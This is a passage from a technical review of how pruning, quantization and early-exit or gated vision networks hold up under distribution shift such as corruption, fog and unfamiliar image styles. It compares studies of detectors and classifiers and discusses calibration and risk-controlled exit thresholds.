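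To compare them fairly, one needs to know how much accuracy a typical model keeps. Taori and colleagues estimated this from 78 standard classifiers trained on ImageNet. They stretched both accuracy scales with the transformation log(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0 and 100%, and fitted a straight line. The line gives a baseline β, the shifted accuracy to expect at each familiar accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference between the two:

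effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(familiar accuracy)

Suppose one model has a familiar accuracy of 80% and a shifted accuracy of 75%, and a second has 90% and 76%. If the baseline predicts shifted accuracies of 68% and 79%, the first model's effective robustness is 75 − 68 = +7 points and the second's is 76 − 79 = −3 points. Effective robustness helps to explain a result, but someone who cared only about the shifted images should pick the second model, since it gets one more in every hundred right.

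The same invented line predicts 86.4% accuracy on shifted images for a model that scores 95% on familiar ones, and 83.2% for a model that scores 93%. The gap grows from 2 points to 3.2 even though both models fall on the line, so a growing gap alone does not show that the weaker model has a special weakness.

Relative robustness also matters for compression. It is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes, here the compressed network's score minus the original's. Relative and effective robustness can have opposite signs. On a test that scored each model by its worst answer within a short stretch of video, classifiers trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, while the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5. They were steadier than other models of similar accuracy, but the training had reduced their accuracy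 so much that they did worse than the networks they came from.

Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set was the main predictor of accuracy on new collections of photographs. The relationship was almost perfectly linear for ImageNetV2, which repeated the original data collection, and architecture made little further difference. Training on much larger datasets helped some models by up to about two points, but one classifier trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the trend.

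If this pattern holds for compact networks, their weakness under distribution shift comes only from their lower accuracy. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to synthetic corruption at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Most tests of compressed networks use synthetic corruption, so their results may not carry over to a new city or a different camera.

### Detector size on corrupted images

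*OD-VIRAT* (2025) tested two families of real-time detectors, YOLOX and RTMDet, on surveillance images. The scores for corrupted images below are averages over four alterations (noise, motion blur, snow and elastic distortion) at five severities. The second column gives the number of arithmetic operations, which is only a rough guide to latency.

| Detector | Operations per image (billions) | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Share kept |
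|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX Nano | 1.2 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 50% |
| YOLOX Tiny | 7.5 | 33.3 | 18.2 | 55% |
| YOLOX Small | 13.3 | 41.1 | 22.5 | 55% |
| YOLOX Medium | 36.7 | 47.3 | 34.8 | 74% |
| YOLOX Large | 77.6 | 52.9 | 41.1 | 78% |
| RTMDet Tiny | 8 | 27.1 | 13.6 | 50% |
| RTMDet Small | 15 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 76% |
| RTMDet Medium | 39 | 57.0 | 44.3 | 78% |
| RTMDet Large | 79 | 59.2 | 47.0 | 79% |

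On corrupted images, the smallest detectors kept half of their clean-image score and the largest kept nearly four fifths. Every RTMDet model lost about the same number of points, between 12.2 and 13.5, so the smallest kept a smaller share because it started with a lower score. But the gap between YOLOX Nano and Large widened from 21.7 points on clean images to 25.4 on corrupted ones.

A better comparison holds clean accuracy fixed. RTMDet Small and YOLOX Large have nearly the same clean score and are within a point of each other on corrupted images, although RTMDet Small does about a fifth of the arithmetic. This agrees with the pattern that Taori and colleagues found for classifiers. An older design, RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, does not fit the pattern. It needs more operations, 128 billion per image, and scored 70.2 on clean images, well above every detector in the table, but only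 44.5 on corrupted ones, below RTMDet Large.

Small networks lost more than the average shows. On objects in the largest of three size classes, which would often be the nearest in a road scene, YOLOX Nano's score fell from 66.5 to 17.3 and YOLOX Large's from 80.0 to 57.9.

The advantage of a larger model also depends on the corruption. In the YOLO12 tests, the 32-bit extra-large detector led the nano version by 14.7 points on clean images. The lead was similar under medium blur, at 13.4 points, but grew to 23.7 under medium noise. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* likewise reports that larger versions were more robust to distortions.

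A designer who needs a faster detector can often do better by lowering its numerical precision than by choosing a smaller model. The medium YOLO12 took 6.3 ms at 16 bits, while the small one took 8.6 ms at 32 bits. Under medium noise, the medium detector scored 35.7 and the small one 25.2. The faster option was also more robust here because its speed came from lower precision rather than a smaller network.

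### Early studies of pruned networks

The first large studies of pruning under shift were more worrying. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained many copies of each network at each level of pruning to average out chance differences between training runs. They looked for images that the pruned copies usually labeled differently from the unpruned ones. Pruning barely changed overall accuracy, but the losses were concentrated in a minority of classes and images. Many of those images were atypical or hard for people to label. The pruned networks were also more sensitive to the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

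If a pruned detector misses the same unusual objects in every frame, these are persistent misses, which a tracker cannot correct by looking again.

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how much of a network can be removed before its accuracy falls noticeably below the original's. They could often remove most of the weights when testing on familiar data, but far fewer, and in some cases almost none, when testing on noisy or corrupted data. Adding corrupted images to the retraining recovered much of the difference, but the designer must know beforehand which corruptions to expect.

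In the same year, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues showed in *A Winning Hand* that a pruned network can match or exceed the original's robustness, depending on the pruning method. Conventional methods, which prune a network gradually or fine-tune it afterwards, reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Methods that search for a good sparse subnetwork could produce small, accurate and robust networks. Some of these methods reset the remaining weights to values from early in training and then retrain them.

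Later work left the question open. Da Silva and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein in which pruning trained networks made them more robust to image corruption. Two networks with the same number of weights removed can differ in robustness, so that number alone is a poor predictor of robustness.

### Quantized networks under shift

Post-training quantization can reduce accuracy only slightly on familiar data. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) rounded the weights of four ImageNet classifiers to 4 bits without quantizing the activations. All four lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), fell from 79.85% to 78.94%.

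Quantization reduced the same network's accuracy much more on shifted data. Its accuracy fell from 39.46% to 33.84% with the most severe contrast corruption in ImageNet-C, and from 33.18% to 28.88% with severe Gaussian noise. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also used PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Quantization did not reduce DeiT-S's accuracy on the training styles, but lowered it from 68.59% to 64.57% when the unseen style was sketches.

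If lower accuracy alone explained the contrast result, each point of accuracy lost on familiar images would have to correspond to about six points lost under that corruption. In the YOLO12 tests, where noise widened the gaps between model sizes, each point separating the small and medium models on familiar images became a little over two under noise. The tasks differ, but the contrast result looks like a special weakness. Its typical size is harder to judge, because the published figures are for the corruptions and styles where accuracy fell most. ResNet-50 lost almost nothing, but this is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general. Its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, so most of its weights almost certainly weren't stored in 4 bits.

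*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) quantized both the weights and activations of a larger transformer, ViT-B. The model's average accuracy over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity was 55.6% at full precision, 54.4% at 8 bits, 47.7% at 6 bits and 28.4% at 3 bits. The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images was 1.7 times as large at 3 bits as at full precision.

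A much larger study found that quantization can help. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, applied 16 quantization methods to ten vision-language models, which learn from captioned images and can match a picture to any written label. Compared with the originals, models with 8-bit weights and activations were on average 8.9% more robust, in relative terms, to noise, blur and changes of brightness and contrast. They did slightly worse on natural shifts, including drawings and photographs chosen for their difficulty.

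Quantization also made the models rely more on backgrounds. Bouguerra and colleagues compared accuracy on animals in expected and unexpected surroundings. Simple post-training quantization widened the relative gap between the two by 2.6 percentage points with 8-bit weights and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. Objects in unusual places are among the most important for a car to recognize.

### Why the results disagree

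Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate losses. Karimov and colleagues divided each detector's loss under corruption by its own score on clean images. By that measure, static 8-bit detectors were more sensitive to noise than their 32-bit originals at every size. The pattern is less clear when the results are converted back into mAP.

| Detector size | Clean, 32-bit | Clean, 8-bit | Medium noise, 32-bit | Medium noise, 8-bit |
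|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 33.3 | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| Small | 47.6 | 41.1 | 25.2 | 21.5 |
| Medium | 52.3 | 48.5 | 35.7 | 31.0 |
| Large | 53.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 35.6 |
| Extra-large | 55.1 | 52.0 | 40.1 | 34.0 |

For three of the five sizes, quantization lowered scores by fewer points in noise than on clean images. Joining the five 32-bit detectors' scores with straight lines gives a rough baseline for effective robustness, though five sizes of one detector are little data. Against that baseline, the small, medium and large 8-bit detectors scored three to four points more in noise than their clean accuracy would predict, and the extra-large one scored about a point less. The nano version falls outside the baseline's range. Depending on the comparison, the same measurements can support the claim that quantization makes detectors fragile or the claim that quantized detectors are sturdier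 than their accuracy suggests. Every 8-bit detector did worse in noise than its 32-bit original, and on this card the 16-bit version would have been faster than the 8-bit one.

Retraining confuses the comparison in a different way. Da Silva and colleagues applied 15 combinations of pruning, quantization and weight sharing (which makes many weights use one of 16 common values) to ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. They tested the compressed networks on CIFAR-10-C and its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100-C, and scored each one's error relative to that of its original network, which was set at 100. On both datasets, 69% of the compressed networks did as well as the original or better. One version of ResNet-50, about eight times smaller than the original, scored 76.7 on CIFAR-10-C, or 23% less error.

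That network's accuracy on clean images also rose, from 88% to 92.7%, which cut its error by 39%. The extra training that came with compression had improved the network generally, though less on corrupted images than on clean ones. Pruning alone, averaged over the three networks, also helped less on corrupted images, reducing clean error on CIFAR-10 by about a fifth and corruption error by 12%. Showing that compression caused the gain would require a comparison with an uncompressed network given the same additional training.

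When Da Silva and colleagues quantized to 8 bits without retraining, the average score worsened to 105.5 on CIFAR-10-C and 109.0 on CIFAR-100-C. Clean accuracy fell too, so this also looks more like a general loss of accuracy than a specific weakness to corruption. Quantization-aware training followed by conversion to 8 bits gave by far the worst average on CIFAR-10-C, 141.8, yet the same procedure with pruning added gave 88.8. This difference is harder to explain, but it may come from a fault in the conversion that scored 141.8.

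The quantization method and the number of bits also matter. Bouguerra and colleagues counted a quantization as failed if the model lost more than 5% of its original accuracy. Simple post-training rounding failed in 62% of evaluations. Rotating the activations first, which spreads a few extreme values over many dimensions and allows a finer grid, cut this to 5.6%. Rotation combined with learned grid spacing never failed.

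Their comparison under shift included only models that had lost less than 2% on familiar data, which excluded the failures. It used 8-bit quantization and corruptions of medium severity. The large losses in the Recti-Q tests came from 4-bit weights, no retraining and the highest severity. Even at that severity, ViT-B lost only 1.2 points on ImageNet-C at 8 bits. The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, since mild quantization has little effect in either direction and harsh quantization does damage. But noise and drawings had opposite effects on the same models within a single study, so differences in method between studies cannot explain that result.

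### Does rounding filter out fine detail?

Bouguerra and colleagues propose that quantization acts as a filter. Just before its final output, a network represents each image as several hundred numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Images differ a lot along some directions in this space and very little along others. The rounding in quantization adds an error of similar size in every direction. If images are spread over 10 units in one direction and 0.4 in another, an error of 0.5 hardly matters in the first but obscures the differences between images in the second.

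On this account, the strong directions carry broad features such as overall shape, and the weak ones carry fine detail. A network that can no longer use fine detail should be less affected by noise, which mostly alters detail, but less accurate on drawings or unusual backgrounds, where a subtle cue may be all that identifies the object.

To test the idea, Bouguerra and colleagues compared the signal along each direction with the rounding error. The ratio of signal to error fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. When classifying images using only the eight strongest directions, the quantized models were more accurate than the originals, but they were less accurate using only the directions beyond the 64th. Rotation preserved more of the intermediate directions, and its best version also prevented the added reliance on backgrounds when the weights had at least 6 bits. This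 result comes closest to an experiment, because changing the supposed cause changed the effect.

The evidence for the filter is good, but its link to robustness is mostly inferred. The measurements used ordinary ImageNet photographs, not noisy images or drawings, and a weak direction in the network's internal space does not necessarily correspond to fine detail in the picture. A more direct test would delete the weak directions from a full-precision network and see whether it handled noise better and drawings worse. The experiments also used simulated quantization, which reproduces the rounding but not the behaviour of a particular chip. The idea also doesn't fit every result. In the Recti-Q tests, DeiT-S with 4-bit weights lost four points under the kind of noise that a filter should help it ignore.

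Cha and colleagues offer an explanation that fits those losses better. Corruption shrinks a classifier's margin, which is the highest-scoring label's lead over the runner-up, so the same rounding error can change more labels. On ImageNet-C, corruption shrank ViT-B's margins by 46%. Suppose the margin on a clean image is 2.0 and rounding lowers it by 1.2. The label stays the same. A 46% reduction would leave a margin of only 1.08, and the same rounding error would then change the label.

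*Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about images, without distribution shift. With 4-bit weights, only 265 answers changed, but the scores behind the answers moved noticeably further than with 8-bit weights. Accuracy on familiar data reflects only changed answers, so it misses shifts in the scores that leave the answers the same.

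Narrow margins explain why accuracy falls further as the number of bits decreases, but they do not explain why rounding sometimes improves accuracy on noisy images. Rounding could both flip labels that have narrow margins and filter out some of the noise. At 8 bits, the rounding error may be too small to flip many labels, so filtering could provide a mild benefit. At 3 or 4 bits, the flips would outweigh that benefit. No study has yet separated the two effects on the same network.

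### Repairs

The simplest fix is to set the quantization grid using more realistic images. Karimov and colleagues did this for static 8-bit detectors by replacing half of the clean sample with degraded images. In medium noise, the extra-large detector improved from 34.0 to 36.2 mAP but lost 1.7 points on clean images. The other four sizes hardly changed.

Recti-Q leaves the quantized network unchanged and trains a small correction to its last layer. The correction takes that layer's input features and adds an adjustment to each class score. Training needs no shifted images and, for ImageNet, used 5% of the original training set. The table shows results for DeiT-S.

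| Shift | Full precision | 4-bit | 4-bit with Recti-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe contrast change | 39.5% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 33.2% | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| Severe impulse noise | 32.8% | 28.9% | 29.2% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 68.6% | 64.6% | 65.7% |

The correction recovered almost half of the loss for contrast, 29% for sketches and no more than a tenth for the two kinds of noise. On sketches, a 6 KB version recovered most of what the full 100 KB version did, so a manufacturer could send it to robots over a slow connection. When the network was quantized to 2 bits, the correction was useless because the network's accuracy on familiar images had already fallen below 5%.

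Some of the benefit may be unrelated to quantization. Under impulse noise, rounding had reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.15 points, yet the correction raised it by more than 7 points. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues did not test the correction on the full-precision networks. If those networks improved as much, Recti-Q would be a general way of retraining the last layer, and the accuracy gap between full-precision and 4-bit networks would remain.

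QuAR, by Cha and colleagues, is a test-time adaptation method that works inside the network. Static quantization uses a fixed grid for the activations, but distribution shift changes the activations. If the values in one channel spread over half their usual range, they use half as many levels, and the channel loses one bit of resolution. In a 6-bit ViT-B, a fifth of the channels lost at least half a bit on corrupted images.

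QuAR keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ for each channel as images arrive. Before an activation x reaches the grid, the method calculates the value it would have if the channel still had its original statistics:

x′ = (x − μ_now) × σ_original / σ_now + μ_original

It then passes on the average of x and x′. Averaging limits the harm from poor estimates of the current statistics. The correction applies to the last four of the network's twelve blocks, and a full-strength version applies just before the final layer. Correcting the first four blocks instead, without the final correction, lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 32.1%, because each later quantizer compounded the change.

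| ViT-B on ImageNet-C | 3 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without QuAR | 28.4% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 54.4% |
| With QuAR | 36.0% | 53.6% | 54.4% | 60.4% |

At 8 bits, the repaired network outperformed the unrepaired full-precision one, which scored 55.6%. But QuAR also raised the full-precision network's score by 3.8 points, so roughly half or more of each gain in the table is ordinary adaptation to the corruption. One could attribute the remaining two to four points to quantization. This full-precision control, which the Recti-Q tests lack, makes Cha and colleagues' result easier to interpret.

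The gains were smaller elsewhere. At 6 bits, QuAR added 5.5 points on sketches of ImageNet objects but only 0.7 on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. A convolutional ResNet-50 gained 1.3 points on ImageNet-C.

The extra computation raised latency by about 10% on a desktop graphics card, from 6.0 to 6.6 ms per image, and by 7% on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. Cha and colleagues have not built a version that runs in integer arithmetic, so both figures were measured without it. QuAR also worked when images arrived one at a time, as they do from a camera. Accuracy over the first 320 images of a new corruption was within about a point of its final level. A car's camera recording ten frames a second would take 32 seconds to capture that many images. Consecutive video frames resemble each other far more than the test images did, so a car might need longer to collect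 equally reliable statistics. It could leave a tunnel, for example, before the correction took full effect.

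## Image tests of networks that vary their computation

A pruned or quantized network does the same amount of work on every image. Other designs save time by doing less work on easy images than on hard ones, so distribution shift can change their speed as well as their accuracy.

### How an early-exit network decides when to stop

An early-exit network is an image classifier with extra classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its intermediate layers. Each exit turns its layer's features into one probability per class, and the largest probability serves as its confidence. If the confidence passes a threshold, the network outputs that exit's label and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise the image continues to the next exit. The last exit answers however low its confidence is. (Each frame gives the sequential test a new observation, but the layers here all process the same image.)

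The designer sets the thresholds on validation images, which the network did not train on. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) first fix the share of images that should leave at each exit. Each share is a constant q times the one before. With three exits and q = 0.5, the shares are 57%, 29% and 14%. The first threshold is the confidence that 57% of the validation images exceed at the first exit, and the later thresholds are set the same way on the images that remain.

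The average time per image is each exit's share of the images multiplied by the time needed to reach that exit, summed over all exits. If the three exits take 5, 10 and 20 ms, the average is 8.6 ms, less than half the time the full network needs. A larger q sends more images to the deeper exits, which takes more time and usually improves accuracy.

A designer can use the saved time to run a larger network. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, compared two sizes of MSDNet, a classifier designed for early exit, on CIFAR-10 images from the same distribution as the training set. At about 26 million operations per image, the large version with early exit had an error of about 6%, compared with about 7.4% for the small version. An image that leaves a large network at its second layer has passed through only a small network, so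 it doesn't benefit from any extra robustness in the later layers.

### Routing within a layer

A network can also vary its computation inside each layer. Wójcik, Devoto and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Computation Modules*, did this with a vision transformer, which represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. They replaced many of its layers with modules that each contain four small networks, called learners, and a gate. For a token z, the module adds up the outputs of the first k learners:

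h(z, k) = s₁(z) + s₂(z) + … + s_k(z)

Each learner refines the sum of the ones before it. The gate, another small network, sets k for each token before any learner runs. In some modules k can be zero, so a token can skip that computation. The gates together account for about 1% of the model's computation.

Training has three stages. First, the learners are trained to reproduce the output of the layer they replace, with one, two, three or all four of them active. The gates then learn to predict the point at which another learner would add little. Finally, the whole network trains with a penalty for using more or less than a target share of its learners, such as 60%. With that penalty alone, the gates selected the same number of learners for every token, so Wójcik and colleagues added two terms that reward variation in this number within and between images.

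On ordinary photographs, the finished network concentrated its computation on objects and used almost none on plain background. A module's running time on an Nvidia A100 rose in proportion to the average number of active learners. That measurement used batches of 128 images, so a processor that receives one camera frame at a time may save less time.

An early-exit network produces an answer before determining whether to stop, whereas a gate selects how much computation to use from the token alone, without checking whether the reduced computation led to a good answer. The target share applies only as an average during training, so the actual share can differ on new images.

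### Leaving too soon or running too long

Suppose fog makes the three-exit network overconfident, so that 80% of images leave at the first exit, 15% at the second and 5% at the third. The average time falls from 8.6 to 6.5 ms, which would look like an improvement if only latency were monitored, but the network gives more wrong answers.

Fog could also make the network unsure. If the shares become 20%, 20% and 60%, the average rises to 15 ms. In a system that allows 12 ms per frame, late answers increase from 14% of frames to 60%, and many will come in a row because fog persists. The designer could stop the network at 12 ms and take the answer from the second exit, but that answer had not met the network's threshold. An attacker can also design inputs that slow such a network down.

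Overconfidence can cause errors even without a shift. In one example, Mofakhami and colleagues ran a clear photograph of a snake through a transformer with an exit at every layer and a confidence threshold of 0.75. The early layers made wrong predictions with high confidence, and the image exited at the fifth layer with the wrong label.

Wójcik and colleagues tested their modules on ImageNet-C and found that average computation fell as the corruption became more severe. Accuracy fell too, as it did for the original transformer, so the network used the least computation on the images it classified least accurately. The gates also selected the minimum or maximum number of learners more often.

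A possible reason is that the gates had learned to use fine detail as a measure of difficulty. Among ordinary photographs, the images that used the most computation were full of fine detail, and the network did little computation on blurred regions. Noise adds fine detail and would push computation towards its maximum, while blur removes detail and would push it towards its minimum. If so, a pedestrian blurred by fog might receive as little computation as empty background. Wójcik and colleagues did not test that, and their results come from a single training run per setting.

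Early exit behaved similarly in a test of image captioning, where the network writes a description piece by piece and can exit early on each piece. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) added three levels of noise to photographs and compared five early-exit methods, including their own, UAT, with the full network. The table gives results for the lowest and highest noise levels. BLEU-4 measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and higher scores are better.

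| Method | BLEU-4, low noise | BLEU-4, high noise | Speed-up, low noise | Speed-up, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 43.1 | 36.4 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| UAT | 41.3 | 35.0 | 1.70× | 1.81× |
| EERS | 39.6 | 32.7 | 1.47× | 1.68× |
| CALM | 39.1 | 31.5 | 1.55× | 1.72× |
| BEEM | 38.6 | 30.6 | 1.60× | 1.82× |
| JEI-DNN | 36.7 | 26.1 | 1.58× | 1.74× |

All five methods ran faster on noisier images. JEI-DNN, which uses a learned gate to decide when to exit, went from 6.4 points behind the full network to 10.3, while UAT's gap narrowed from 1.8 points to 1.4. Exiting earlier on noisy images is therefore not always a mistake, since the later layers may add little when the image is poor.

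Evidence that these networks run too long on corrupted images is harder to find. Khazem (2026) writes in *SAFE-KD* that corrupted images go deeper into his early-exit network, but gives no depth measurements for them. The two studies that measured computation under corruption both found that it fell.

Extra layers can also introduce errors. In 2019 Kaya, Hong and Dumitras described "overthinking", in which a network reaches the right answer at an intermediate layer but keeps computing, sometimes until it reaches a wrong one. In the tests by Mofakhami and colleagues, a small MSDNet that used about half its layers on average scored 71.8% on CIFAR-100. An ideal rule that stopped processing each image as soon as an exit matched the full network's answer scored 71.6%. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the result shows that half the layers could be enough.

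*Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) proved a more reassuring result for residual networks, a common design in which each block adds a correction to its input. If a deep enough network can fit the training data well and all the exits are trained together, there is a threshold at which the network correctly labels every training image that leaves early. There is also a limit on how many exits an image must pass before it can leave, and this limit does not grow with the network's depth.

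The proof covers only the training images. On CIFAR-10 test images, the networks became more confident in their wrong answers with depth, so a stricter threshold may delay these errors without preventing them. Loosening the threshold also reduced accuracy faster in a network with an exit after every block than in one with an exit after every sixth block, because more exits create more chances to stop too early.

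### The price of speed on unfamiliar images

Kubaty and colleagues measured how much accuracy early exit loses under a shift in style. They trained a ResNet-34 with exits on the photographs in DomainNet, which shows the same object classes in six styles, and tested it on all six. The table gives the accuracy of the standard network when it may use 25%, 50% or 75% of the full computation on average.

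| Style | 25% budget | 50% budget | 75% budget | Points lost from 75% to 50% | Points lost from 50% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (familiar) | 58.23% | 76.25% | 78.91% | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| Clip art | 18.23% | 28.90% | 36.01% | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| Paintings | 17.57% | 26.80% | 33.73% | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Sketches | 9.27% | 17.33% | 22.50% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Infographics | 5.73% | 10.72% | 14.43% | 3.7 | 5.0 |
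| Quick drawings | 1.37% | 1.84% | 2.35% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Cutting the budget from 75% to 50% lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on photographs and 7.1 on clip art, which is 3% and 20% of the accuracy at the larger budget. The percentage scale explains only part of this difference. On the logarithmic scale that Taori and colleagues used to compare classifiers, the drop is still about twice as large on clip art.

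Cutting the budget further, from 50% to 25%, lowers accuracy by 18.0 points on photographs and 10.7 on clip art, so photographs now lose more. Between 50% and 75% of the budget, accuracy is nearly flat on photographs but still rising on clip art. Testing only on familiar images would therefore understate how much accuracy the 50% setting loses under shift.

These figures leave some doubt about how much time was saved. Kubaty and colleagues do not make clear whether the budgets for unfamiliar styles are the computation spent on those images or the computation that the same thresholds would use on photographs. If the network exited later or earlier than planned on the unfamiliar images, the rows compare different amounts of computation. The network was also poor at every unfamiliar style, and its 2% accuracy on quick drawings could hardly have fallen further.

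### When confidence no longer matches accuracy

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated exit is right on about 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group images by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A perfectly calibrated exit has an error of zero.

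Temperature scaling is a common repair. It divides an exit's class scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it, and the designer picks the value that best fits held-out images. On DomainNet photographs, it cut the average error across exits from 0.21 to 0.02. On clip art, the same repair raised the error from 0.04 to 0.18, and calibration worsened on the other four unfamiliar styles as well. (Kubaty and colleagues write that it improved on unseen styles, which contradicts their own figures.)

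The original network was probably underconfident on photographs. Its accuracy fell on clip art, where its low confidence happened to match its accuracy. Temperature scaling corrected the underconfidence, which left the network overconfident on clip art.

Calibrating the network with temperature scaling hardly affected accuracy at a fixed budget. On clip art at half the budget, the calibrated network scored 29.35% and the original 28.90%. With a fixed budget, the order in which images reach the confidence needed to stop computing matters more than the confidence values, and temperature scaling changes that order only slightly. The values matter when a designer reuses a threshold set on familiar data, because an overconfident network passes it more often and stops sooner than planned. Comparing networks at the same amount of computation hides this failure.

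Mofakhami and colleagues look up how often each exit was right on validation images with similar confidence, instead of using raw confidence directly. The network stops when that rate reaches a target. With a target of 73% on CIFAR-100, an ordinary confidence threshold gave a large MSDNet 72.7% accuracy using an average of 2.4 of its eight layers. A version of the lookup method reached 74.0% with an average of 3.0 layers.

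The lookup table's quality depends on the validation images used to build it, and Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle unfamiliar data well. They suggest updating the table with fresh data, but each update requires correct labels, which a car driving through fog does not have.

Kubaty and colleagues propose a different score. A small added network predicts whether an image should stop at the current exit, which it should if the current label is correct or no later exit would give the correct one. An image that no exit would label correctly should therefore stop at the first exit instead of using the full computation. On the unfamiliar styles in DomainNet, this score beat temperature scaling in 10 of 15 comparisons, and it reached 30.27% accuracy on clip art at half the budget.

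The new score saves computation, but it is not a reliable measure of whether a label is correct. A high value can mean either that the label is right or that the network cannot label the image correctly at all. On clip art, the score's calibration error as a measure of correctness was 0.51. A planner that received these labels would need another way to tell the two cases apart.

### Thresholds with a risk guarantee

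A designer may prefer to choose an acceptable error rate and derive the threshold from it. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a way to do this. In a simple version with one early exit, the designer runs n labelled calibration images through the network and counts those that leave early with a wrong label. Lowering the confidence threshold can only increase this count. The designer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

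(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

where δ is the target. With 999 images and a target of 5%, the threshold may allow up to 49 errors. The extra 1 covers the possibility that the next image will also be an error. The guarantee is that a new image has at most a 5% chance of leaving early with a wrong label, on average over the possible calibration sets.

The proof requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new image is then no more likely to cause an error than any calibration image. A foggy image that follows 999 clear ones breaks this condition, so the theorem gives no limit on the error rate in fog.

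Khazem's SAFE-KD uses conformal risk control to set a threshold for each exit. It aims to limit the error rate among images that leave early, which is stricter than limiting the share of all images that leave early with a wrong label. If half the images leave early and 5% of all images leave early with a wrong label, the error rate among those that leave early is 10%. SAFE-KD also trains every exit to imitate a teacher network and to agree with the final exit. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-100 images with a 5% target. Risk is the error rate among images that leave early, and depth is the average share of the network used.

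| Rule for leaving | Observed risk | Overall accuracy | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | 6.8% | 81.5% | 72% |
| Low entropy (probability concentrated on few labels) | 7.5% | 80.9% | 65% |
| SAFE-KD | 4.8% | 82.3% | 59% |

SAFE-KD was the only method to meet the target, and it used the least computation. Much of this saving came from its training. When it was trained without the teacher and the agreement between exits, its average depth rose to 88% and its accuracy fell to 79.5%.

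The 4.8% risk was measured in a test, and the method's theoretical guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. Khazem writes that the guarantee covers a "confidence shortfall event", in which the network gives the true class too little probability. He expects such events to track wrong labels in practice.

Setting the thresholds separately can also let the combined error rate exceed the target. Suppose the target is 5%. The first exit accepts 600 of 1,000 images and gets 30 wrong, or 5%. The second exit, tested on all 1,000, accepts those 600 and 200 others and gets 32 wrong, or 4%. Both meet the target. In use, though, the second exit labels only the 200 others, because the first 600 have already left. If only 6 of its 32 errors are among those 600, the other 26 are among the 200, an error rate of 13%. Together the two exits then get 56 of 800 images wrong, or 7%. Khazem leaves a bound on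 the combined risk to future work.

He also tested SAFE-KD on CIFAR-10-C at the third of its five severities. The mean corruption error at the first exit was 30.2, compared with 35.4 for an early-exit network trained without a teacher. At the final exit, the errors were 20.9 and 22.1. SAFE-KD's training helped most at the first exit, but stopping there still loses much of the full network's robustness.

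Khazem argues that the thresholds protect against corruption because it lowers confidence and so sends images to the deeper layers. If so, some of the 41% saving in depth would disappear on corrupted images. He doesn't report the depth or the risk among early exits for these images, so neither the proof nor the tests establish that the 5% limit holds for them.

### Adjusting the threshold in use

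UAT, Bajpai and Hanawal's method, changes the exit threshold while the network is running and needs no labels to do so. It is a form of test-time adaptation that leaves the network's weights alone. For each input, UAT picks one of ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1.0 and afterwards calculates a reward:

reward = confidence × reliability − λ × exit layer

The reliability score comes from a small network trained to give high values to examples the exits classified well. The input leaves the network when confidence multiplied by reliability passes the threshold. The constant λ sets the penalty for each extra layer. UAT favours thresholds with a high average reward, but adds a bonus to those it has rarely tried so that it does not settle too early on a poor one.

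Bajpai and Hanawal prove a limit on UAT's risk, assuming that the reliability score approximates the chance of being right. Distribution shift can break that assumption because the score comes from a network trained on familiar data. The method does not need the calibration images and new images to be exchangeable, but the proof does not ensure that the score stays accurate in fog.

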